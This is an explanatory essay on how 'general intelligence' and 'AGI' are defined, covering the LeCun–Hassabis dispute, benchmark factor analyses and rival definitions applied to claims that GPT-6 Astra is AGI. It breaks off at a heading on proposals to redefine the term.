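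Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he said that a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains and today's large AI models come close to being such systems. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

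LeCun answered that the disagreement was "largely one of vocabulary". He had already told an audience in Paris in February 2025 that "AGI" was "kind of a misnomer", as Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* records. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he said "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". People rarely volunteer during an argument that it is about a word, so his claim is worth testing.

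### Counting what a brain can do

LeCun's argument for human specialisation uses arithmetic he had presented years earlier in the AI Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. Suppose a system sees a row of lights, each on or off, and has to answer yes or no. Two lights can form four patterns. A rule assigns one of the two answers to each pattern, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. With *n* lights there are 2^*n* patterns and 2^(2^*n*) rules, so ten lights already allow about 10^308 rules.

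The nerve from one human eye has about a million fibres, and LeCun treated each fibre as a light that is either on or off. That gives 2^1,000,000 possible patterns, a number with 301,030 digits. The number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power of that number.

A brain that stores *B* bits can be in at most 2^*B* different states, so it can't hold more than 2^*B* different rules. If it has 100 trillion connections and each stores 32 bits, *B* is 3.2 × 10^15, which has only 16 digits. Such a brain could only ever follow an extremely small share of the possible rules.

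The arithmetic is right, but the limit applies to everything else too. By the same count, this brain couldn't cover every rule for just 52 lights, because 2^52 is about 4.5 × 10^15. A computer that stored one bit on each of the 10^80 or so atoms in the observable universe would fall short at 266 lights. If being general means being able to follow every possible rule, no person or machine will ever be general.

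Nearly all of these rules are also useless. "Say yes if there is a snake" is a short rule that covers an enormous number of patterns, but a typical rule assigns an answer to each pattern as if by coin toss, so the only way to state it is to list every answer, as in Block's table of conversations. LeCun replies that what looks random to us may have structure we aren't equipped to notice. For example, we describe a gas by its pressure and temperature and treat the rest of what its molecules do as heat, but their movements might have structure that we can't perceive.

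LeCun gave another example on the same podcast, one that doesn't depend on counting useless rules. He imagined a surgeon cutting a baby's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random order. The signals would contain as much information as before, but LeCun was sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people. The part of the brain that handles vision mostly connects neighbouring points, because neighbouring points in the world tend to belong together, and the surgery would separate them.

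This is a claim about how people learn, and it could be false. It also shows how specialisation can reduce the number of examples needed for learning. A simple neural network that connects every input to every unit in its next layer learns scrambled pictures as easily as ordinary ones. But it needs more examples of ordinary pictures than a convolutional network, the kind LeCun pioneered, whose design assumes that neighbouring points are related.

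### Turing machines and limited resources

Hassabis's reply relied on an idea of Turing's that is older than the imitation game. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a fixed list of instructions. Some of these machines are universal, which means they can carry out any program written on the tape. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper and patience could do the same by hand, so in that sense there is no limit to which programs a human brain can carry out. The person with the scrambled optic nerve could, in principle, work out the new order of the fibres and calculate what was in front of their eyes.

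LeCun gave his fullest answer in a paper he co-wrote, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). LeCun and his co-authors doubt that the brain is obviously equivalent to a Turing machine, even approximately, but say it wouldn't matter if it were. They argue that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". LeCun and his co-authors deny confusing two kinds of intelligence, because they think people have neither.

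Hassabis's argument has a gap that his critics could have pressed harder. He said that a general system could *learn* anything computable, but being able to carry out any program doesn't establish that, because carrying out a program is much easier than finding the right one. A patient clerk could follow the instructions of a chess program without being able to learn those instructions from watching games.

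### No free lunch, and a formula for intelligence

Both men accept the "no free lunch" theorem, which limits what learning can do. Suppose a learner has seen the right answers for three of the four patterns of the two lights. Of the 16 possible rules, two fit what it has seen, and they give different answers for the fourth pattern. If both rules are equally likely, no way of guessing beats a coin toss. More generally, the theorem says that all learning methods do equally well on cases they haven't seen, when their results are averaged over every possible problem and each problem counts equally. A method that does better than average on some problems must therefore do worse on others.

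Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that no machine could be good at everything computable. They restate the theorem in terms of energy, arguing that a system that divides a finite supply among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a separate argument, since the theorem would hold even if energy were unlimited.

"Universal intelligence", the thing Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing with general intelligence, has a technical meaning. It comes from Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a formula:

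Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, which may be a person, an animal or a program.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, which gives the agent observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward has a limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
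- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight that the environment gets. One with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

An agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), is its total score across all environments, with simple ones counting most. Legg and Hutter explained in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that they couldn't weight the environments equally because there are infinitely many.

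The unequal weights also explain why the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't make the formula pointless. The theorem gives a world of coin tosses the same weight as an orderly one. If orderly worlds count for more, a learner that tries simple explanations first will do better than one that doesn't. Hutter's AIXI scores highest. It is a theoretical agent that does as well in any environment as a general agent can, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

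Nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly. Finding K for every environment would require a way to tell whether any given program will ever stop, as *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) points out, and Turing proved that no such method exists. The formula has no cut-off above which an agent counts as general. A very simple agent gets a low score and a person presumably gets a higher one, so we can't use the formula to decide whether LeCun or Hassabis is using "general" correctly.

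### Was it only vocabulary?

We can see what each man believes more clearly if we separate three senses of "generality". Generality-1 is the ability to do well at every possible task with limited resources. Generality-2 is the ability to compute anything computable with unlimited resources. Generality-3 is the ability to learn a very wide range of the tasks that people care about.

Neither man thinks people have generality-1. Hassabis conceded this when he said that finite systems must specialise. He thinks people have generality-2, or nearly, and LeCun and his co-authors are willing to grant this for the sake of argument. Both men think people have generality-3. Goldfeder and colleagues say that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which agrees with Hassabis's post.

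They also agree that a cheap computer can beat Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human player, at chess. LeCun calls Carlsen bad at chess because he compares his play with what is computationally possible, while Hassabis is impressed because he compares it with what one would expect of a hunter-gatherer. Two people might disagree in the same way about whether a five-foot ten-year-old is tall.

LeCun also expects machines to eventually match people in every domain. Commenters on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a LessWrong post, noticed that such machines would meet most people's definition of AGI, although he says there is no such thing. So his diagnosis is correct on the question that started the exchange, whether human intelligence is general.

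LeCun and his co-authors answer the objection that this is all semantics by saying that semantics are extremely important when a whole field is defining its goal. They fear that people who think human intelligence is general will aim to copy humans and neglect useful things that humans can't do. They would replace AGI with a goal based on how fast a system adapts. This is a metalinguistic negotiation, a dispute about which terms and concepts to use, and Hassabis could take part in it without changing his mind about brains.

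One of their claims doesn't depend on the choice of words. They say a system built to fold both proteins and laundry is highly unlikely to beat a specialist at either. Their main example is AlphaFold, a system built by Hassabis's own company that predicts the shapes of proteins. But they allow that a broad system might keep up with specialists if it had specialised parts and sent each task to the right one. Unless they say how to recognise such parts, they could explain away any broad system that beat a specialist by calling it a collection of specialists.

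### What remains is about language models

On the podcast, LeCun also said that the plan to reach superintelligence by training ever larger language models was "just never going to work". This forecast doesn't depend on the word "general". Hassabis's post on X didn't answer it, but both men discussed the subject a month later at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

They spoke in separate sessions, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI, by which he meant a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. He gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the decade and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He said that current systems couldn't learn continuously or from just a few examples,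 and that they needed better long-term memory, reasoning and planning.

LeCun said that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. He argued that language is easy, which is why systems can pass the bar exam when there are still no domestic robots. To plan, a system has to predict the consequences of its actions, and he thought it could learn to do this only from the real world, for instance from video. It should also ignore details that nobody could predict, because a model that tries to forecast every pixel of a video will fail, as would a physicist who tried to track every molecule in a gas.

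LeCun and Hassabis agreed that the language models of early 2026 fell short of human ability and that machines would eventually match it. They disagreed about whether such models were most of the way there or a dead end.

Even this could turn into an argument about what counts as a language model. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun says that a "pure" language model can't search for a solution, and that models which produce many candidate answers and pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". Suppose a company adds memory, search and continual learning to a language model and it reaches human level. Hassabis could say that language models needed a couple of breakthroughs, and LeCun could say that the result isn't a language model. To avoid this, they need to discuss which components a system needs. LeCun does this when he predicts that search over words won't be enough and that a system must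 search among abstract representations of the world. He would be wrong if a system that predicts and searches only through words or other tokens learned to run a household, whatever people called the system.

By mid-2026 their views had moved further apart. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, Hassabis said at Google's developer conference that humanity was "standing in the foothills of the singularity", and he thought AGI possible within five years. He expected its arrival to be "10 times the industrial revolution at 10 times the speed".

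LeCun suggested that current language models weren't intelligent. He cited a saying adapted from the psychologist Jean Piaget, that intelligence is what you do when you don't know. He took this to mean that intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in stored knowledge or learned skills. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture in May looks like a counterexample, since nobody knew the answer. The model had had extensive training in mathematics, but so has every mathematician who solves an open problem.

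### Do abilities in AI models rise together?

LeCun and Hassabis both use "general" for how many things a system can do or learn. Psychologists who study intelligence use it for a single factor that may lie behind people's performance on many different mental tests. Charles Spearman proposed this factor, *g*, in 1904 after noticing that people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Researchers use factor analysis to measure this pattern and find a few underlying quantities that account for the differences in people's scores. In humans, the largest usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variance in scores.

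This bears on the question, left open earlier, of whether strength in proofs and contract law predicts strength in something quite different. Researchers can now study that question in AI by treating each model like a person taking the tests. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) explains that until recently there were too few capable models to do this.

Three studies each found one dominant factor in AI models' test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used public scores on tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used ten popular benchmarks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, followed this pattern over time.

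| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Variance explained by the main factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis, with one general factor and one for knowledge and reading | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Exploratory factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal component analysis | 90%, or 77% after removing the trend over time |

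*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an analysis that found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, rather than a single factor. But comprehension was correlated with both the others, at 0.51 and 0.43, so the abilities still tended to rise together.

These figures are higher than the human ones, partly for mundane reasons. Some of the tests overlap heavily. Ilić and Gignac's tests of ethics, health and miscellaneous knowledge were correlated at 0.98 or more, so they were close to being the same test. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, which is why Krakauer's figure fell from 90 to 77 per cent once the trend over time was removed. Larger models tend to score higher too. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the values adjusted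 during training.

Krakauer also found signs that the common factor was weakening. On four tests, it explained 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among models from the following months, and 64 per cent among models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. This decline would fit LeCun's view that progress comes from specialisation, but the last group contained only four models, far too few to establish a trend.

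Krakauer also reports that once the common factor is removed, the remaining parts of the scores are mostly negatively correlated, and interprets this as underlying specialisation. Much of this negative correlation is a side effect of the calculation. Removing the common factor from five tests that count about equally forces the remaining correlations to average about −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24. Advanced mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated positively, as did school arithmetic and programming, and these pairings are more informative.

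A common factor in test scores doesn't prove that general intelligence is a real property of these systems. Krakauer distinguishes a pattern in the scores from a single capacity that causes the pattern. Large cities have more cinemas, hospitals and restaurants than small ones, so a factor analysis of cities would find one strong factor, but it would reflect their size and wealth rather than a general ability to have amenities. Models that share training text and differ mainly in size could produce the same sort of pattern.

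The case for a real capacity would be stronger if making a model better at geometry also made it better at contract law, without any training in law, or if researchers found one mechanism inside models that both tasks depend on. It would also help if scores on existing tests predicted scores on very different ones. Ilić and Gignac declined to call their factor general intelligence partly because none of their tests measured spatial ability. Krakauer's five tests covered general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, so we can't tell from them whether a model that improves in those areas also gets better at predicting what will fall off a table when a robot pulls the tablecloth.

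## Whether GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence

In January 2026 LeCun and Hassabis agreed that existing AI systems fell well short of human ability. Eight months later two leaders of the AI industry said that AGI had arrived, both referring to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September. The model can operate a computer by itself, moving between browsers, spreadsheets and other programs much as an office worker does.

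### Two declarations and no definition

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model that marked the arrival of AGI, and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra qualified. Asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term was no longer a contractual trigger, as it had been in OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept," according to a report from The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

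He was vaguer still in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" with the previous model, Astra or the next one. This is a prediction about how people will use a word, so a Gallup poll would settle it, even though Turing thought such a poll an absurd way to settle whether machines think.

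Brockman's colleagues gave other answers. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on the launch, reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had recently said OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80 per cent of the way there. All three presumably knew much the same things about Astra, so they probably differed mostly over what "AGI" means.

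On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", but he didn't say what he meant by it. Nvidia made the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra.

Huang had made a similar announcement in March, that time using a definition of AGI from the podcaster Lex Fridman. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Fridman asked when an AI could start a technology company and grow it until it was worth a billion dollars, and suggested five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang said, adding that Fridman had said a billion but hadn't said forever. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

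Stated without the word "AGI", Huang's position in March was that an AI could build a company briefly worth a billion dollars but couldn't build Nvidia. The two claims are consistent, and the first could be true. But building such a company would be a strange test of general intelligence, because nearly everyone has never done it, and an AI might do it by launching thousands of trivial apps until investors greatly overvalued one.

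### What the critics denied

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes his complaint that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". According to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang does, since he sells the chips, but that doesn't make him wrong. The complaint about definitions is more serious. Astronomers had a body with the authority to redefine "planet", and Marcus denies that a chip company has that authority over "AGI".

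Other critics attacked the claim itself. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a good, testable prediction, but Brockman never said that Astra could do everything an eight-year-old can, and he might well agree with Walsh.

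The pioneers of the term don't agree either. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, spoke to several people who have worked on general AI for years. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, because they could do things nobody had trained them for. They were barely articulate, but he treats generality and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a system can be general without being very good, just as a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach objects that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to train on the whole internet. He wants one that has read far less than we have and reasons much better than any human can. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, says it lets him get more done but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and he finds it lacks a creative spark.

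Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel could agree about everything Astra does and still give opposite answers when asked whether it is AGI.

### Seven definitions

To apply the subscript gambit here, we need more than two versions of "AGI". We use seven below and give them names, because numbers would be hard to keep apart.

**AGI-Charter** is from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen 2026) sets this definition beside the launch claim. **AGI-Billion** is Fridman's test.

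**AGI-Levels** comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind, who proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. An "emerging" AGI is at least as good as an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" one matches at least the median skilled adult at most of them, and higher levels match the top 10 per cent, the top 1 per cent and finally everybody. Like the levels of autonomous driving, the scale was meant to let people say how far a system had got without first agreeing where AGI begins.

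**AGI-Domains** comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. It requires an AI system to have the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten cognitive domains, such as reasoning, memory and visual processing, each worth a tenth of the total score.

**AGI-Learning** is the standard of François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests. A system meets this standard if it can learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. Chollet doesn't measure a system's intelligence by what it already knows.

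**AGI-Minimal** is the definition used by Shane Legg, co-author of the formula for universal intelligence. Kahn reports that Legg regards an AI agent that can do the sorts of mental task most people can as the natural minimum. In March 2026, Legg and others at DeepMind proposed testing for general intelligence by comparing AI with a representative sample of adults in ten faculties, including attention and social cognition. A system would have to match the median adult in all ten.

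AGI-List is a set of ten tasks that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. They count success on eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality.

Most of the evidence in the table comes from the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the years.

| Definition | Test | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
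|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-Charter | The charter specifies none | 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 41.4% on AutomationBench | Not shown |
| AGI-Billion | An AI starts a company and makes it worth $1 billion | No known example in September 2026 | Not met |
| AGI-Levels | Performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks, compared with skilled adults | Very strong in mathematics and coding, with many kinds of task untested | At least "emerging"; "competent" is plausible but not shown |
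| AGI-Domains | A score of 100% over ten cognitive domains | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025, before Astra existed | Unknown |
| AGI-Learning | ARC-AGI-3, which tests part of the definition | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up | Passed the test in one set-up, but ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI |
| AGI-Minimal | Match the median adult in ten faculties | In November Legg gave a 65% chance of reaching it before 2028 | Not yet, by Legg's own estimate |
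| AGI-List | Eight of ten tasks | Can formalise advanced proofs, but has no Oscar-calibre screenplay to its name | Not met |

The Society's main figures match their sources. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds the score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 97.6 to 98 per cent. OpenAI also gives the score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes a task. The Society carefully distinguished which system had done what. That same week OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, but a more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The proof is therefore evidence about what OpenAI can build, and only partly about Astra.

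The Charter row matters most for Brockman because it gives his own company's definition. None of those three scores measures whether Astra does most valuable work better than the people now doing it. TechRepublic noted in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* that one of OpenAI's own tests of economically valuable work was missing from the launch results. The definition also has a flaw that no test can fix. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, pointed out to Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. AI can change all of these. If a model drafts contracts for pennies, drafting contracts will soon be a smaller share of economically valuable work, so the model's success at that task will make the task count for less under the definition.

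The financial analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that "it's a hypothetical" until somebody can point to one. Huxiu describes a more modest attempt, a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, carelessly approved staff leave, and lost $62,000 in four months.

Marcus and Brundage's list has the opposite problem from Fridman's test, because it is specific but very demanding. Its tasks range from laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours to writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence, and it is right about the screenplay, which very few well-educated adults could write. According to an unsigned summary, *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*,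 Marcus credits Astra with one or two of the ten tasks. Even if that count is too low, Astra is a long way from eight.

With these labels, most of the September disagreement disappears, because Brockman, Walsh and Marcus could all be right. Brockman thinks Astra is near the threshold most people have in mind, Walsh thinks it lacks some abilities that every child has, and Marcus thinks it fails AGI-List. Huang also posted in September that AGI had arrived, but his claim can't be compared with theirs because he never said which kind of AGI he meant.

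### One model, two scores

The same model got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small puzzle games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how few moves they need. Earlier in 2026, AI models did very badly on the test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Opus 4.7.

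According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model sees and can remember. ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets the model carry notes from one move to the next, but not the private reasoning behind them. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps that reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long.

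OpenAI had complained about the standard approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its researchers were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, could hardly play these games. They found that the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When they kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

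Someone who forgot all their thinking after each turn of an unfamiliar board game might still win by leaving themselves good notes. But they would play worse than someone with an ordinary memory, and would have to think much harder about each move. Astra's results look similar. With the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5 per cent on the "low" setting for reasoning effort to 62.7 per cent on the highest. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent on every setting, including "none".

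Nobody disputes GPT-6 Astra's two scores, since ARC Prize published both on the same day. The model scored 62.7 per cent with only its notes and 99.9 per cent with its reasoning preserved. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the lower score as the true one, but the two scores measure different things. If we call the model in the first setup Astra-1 and in the second Astra-2, no disagreement about the scores remains. Which of them counts as "the system" depends on what we want to know. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, while a customer who uses Astra in ChatGPT gets something more like Astra-2.

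The headline is also misleading about where the skill came from, because a harness that preserves a model's reasoning helps only if the model reasons well. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two kinds of help and it scored only 38.3 per cent, although on a different set of games.

Astra-2 seems the fairer choice for comparing Astra with people, because the human testers could also remember what they had been thinking. On 96 per cent of levels, it used fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. The AGI Society gives this figure without mentioning that it comes only from the adapter runs. Even Astra-1 may have beaten the typical player, since OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent. But that estimate is for the public games, and Astra's scores are for ARC Prize's semi-private set.

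ARC Prize and OpenAI still have a real disagreement. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, so it thinks an AGI should be able to keep good notes. OpenAI thinks a test should use the memory a model has in practice. They could settle the useful part of this disagreement by testing whether models that do badly with only their notes also do badly on projects lasting months, where even a summary of their reasoning has to leave most of it out.

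"As efficiently as a human" also has two meanings. Astra was more efficient than people in moves, but not in money. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they tried, and Astra's best run cost nearly $19,000. The costs would be equal only if the test had more than 1,400 games, and it has far fewer.

ARC Prize had predicted that efficiency in moves would continue to separate people from machines. It now thinks this is true only of brute-force methods, and that once a leading model has worked out a game's rules, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It still declined to call Astra AGI. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. So ARC Prize wasn't moving the goalposts, which critics often accuse sceptics of doing.

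Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* marks the model as deprecated and suggests the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Even in September, it was hard to say what made the first Astra special. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that it performed about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a broad index of intelligence, though it was much better as a coding agent. Brockman's remark that the previous model might have been the threshold was perhaps more accurate than his slogan.

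### What they still disagree about

One remaining disagreement is about reliability. Few employers would keep someone who failed at half their tasks, and Huxiu cites a measurement in which the time a model could work independently fell from 12 hours to 70 minutes when the required success rate rose from 50 to 80 per cent.

If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, a model that completed half of its 12-hour tasks would complete 80 per cent of tasks lasting just under four hours. The reported task length for 80 per cent success is less than a third of that. This suggests that models fail not only through random errors during long tasks, but also because some fairly short tasks are too hard for them. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, had a similar problem when he asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he told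 Roytburg that he "had to sit there babysitting it for three hours". He was using the older model, so his experience isn't direct evidence against Astra.

Brockman and his critics also seem to disagree about learning. Stratechery's interviewer suggested that a system might need to keep learning from experience to be AGI, whereas today's models mostly write things down and reread them later. Brockman called the difference a detail. He said that what matters is whether a system can learn from you and adapt to your needs, and he was amazed by how much a scratchpad had let the models do.

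He may be right, since people rely on notebooks too, but the evidence is mixed. During the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra invented its own shorthand to record how the pieces worked and what it planned to do, which is impressive. Huxiu objects that Astra discards the shorthand at the end, so nothing builds up from one task to the next. Brockman said that OpenAI's staff had painstakingly written instructions teaching its models how the company does things, and that some of these now make Astra perform worse. He took this as a sign that Astra generalises better than the people who wrote them. It also shows that a system that learns by reading its notes must be able to recognise when to disregard them.

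A company could test this without using the word "AGI". It could give Astra and a new employee the same job for three months and compare how many of their first month's mistakes each was still making in the third. If Astra improved as much as the employee, it would be hard to maintain that it can't learn. If it improved less, Brockman's detail would be important.

The third disagreement is about the economy. Halperin thinks share prices are a poor guide to whether AGI is coming, because they reflect too many things at once. After Huang's post, Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 per cent. Halperin would rather look at real interest rates, which are adjusted for inflation.

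People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies that expect a boom want to borrow and build. Lenders can therefore charge more. In a standard economic model,

r = ρ + γg

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect, and *γ* is how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. If *γ* is 1, each extra percentage point of expected growth adds a point to the interest rate, which is Halperin's rule of thumb. So if investors came to expect growth of 10 per cent a year instead of 2, real rates should rise by about eight points.

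Real interest rates have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of that to companies' enormous spending on data centres. But Astra's release hardly moved them. He also cites work by the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major AI releases and stayed lower for weeks, so investors seem, if anything, to have been disappointed.

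This is evidence about what investors expect, and they could be wrong. It also matters much more for some definitions than for others. A system could match the median adult in all ten of DeepMind's faculties and still take years to change the economy, because companies are slow to reorganise. But a system that already outperformed people at most valuable work should raise economic growth before long. Anyone who says that Astra has AGI-Charter should therefore explain why bond investors don't expect faster growth.

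### Driving to the Bay Area

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared the argument over definitions to driving to the Bay Area. A driver setting out from Chicago doesn't need to decide whether "the Bay Area" means San Francisco, Oakland or San Jose until they are nearly there, because the route is the same for most of the way.

*Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near*, a post from January 2025, had drawn a stronger conclusion from a similar comparison. It argued that "AGI" was losing its meaning because AGI was near, just as "Let's go to New York!" loses its meaning when you say it in Times Square. Huxiu instead argues that the disagreement shows Astra hasn't crossed the line, because people would have stopped arguing if it had.

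Disagreement about whether GPT-6 Astra is artificial general intelligence can't, on its own, support either answer. People have argued for more than two thousand years about what a just society would be like, and that doesn't show that one was ever close. Nor does disagreement show that something hasn't arrived, since astronomers could already see Pluto while they argued about whether it was a planet.

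Irving's comparison is better because it concerns what the definitions imply, not how much people argue. GPT-2, which produced nonsense when Bender and Koller asked it about the bear, would have failed all seven tests in the table, so there was no need to choose between them. We need to choose now because AI systems have changed, not because the meanings of the words have. Astra passes Chollet's test in one set-up, may be "competent" on DeepMind's scale, and plainly fails Marcus and Brundage's list.

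But the comparison assumes that the points people call AGI are close together, like San Francisco and San Jose, which are about an hour apart. If Agüera y Arcas is right that the first large language models were already general, and Goertzel is right that Astra still lacks something essential, then AI reached one of these points years ago and still hasn't reached another. The remaining abilities might also require a different approach. LeCun thinks they do, because he expects language models never to reach human level however much they improve. Legg's estimate of 65 per cent for AGI-Minimal before 2028 fits Irving's picture much better. If models meet most of the remaining definitions within a few years, the differences between the definitions will have mattered only briefly, but they will have mattered all along if Astra's successors keep proving theorems and still can't run a shop.

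## Proposals to redefine or abandon the term AGI

Whether Astra is AGI depends on the definition, and several researchers had decided before its release that the term should be redefined or abandoned. Their proposals are conceptual engineering, so we can ask what purpose each change would serve and what its drawbacks would be.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of change explication, which means replacing a loose concept with a more exact one. His example was "warmer", which physicists replaced with temperature. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, sets out Carnap's four requirements. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases, have exact rules of use, help people state general laws, and be simple. Temperature does well on all four, since what feels warmer usually has the higher temperature,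 a thermometer gives an exact rule for using the concept, and temperature appears in simple laws about gases. None of the proposed replacements for AGI meets these requirements nearly as well.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

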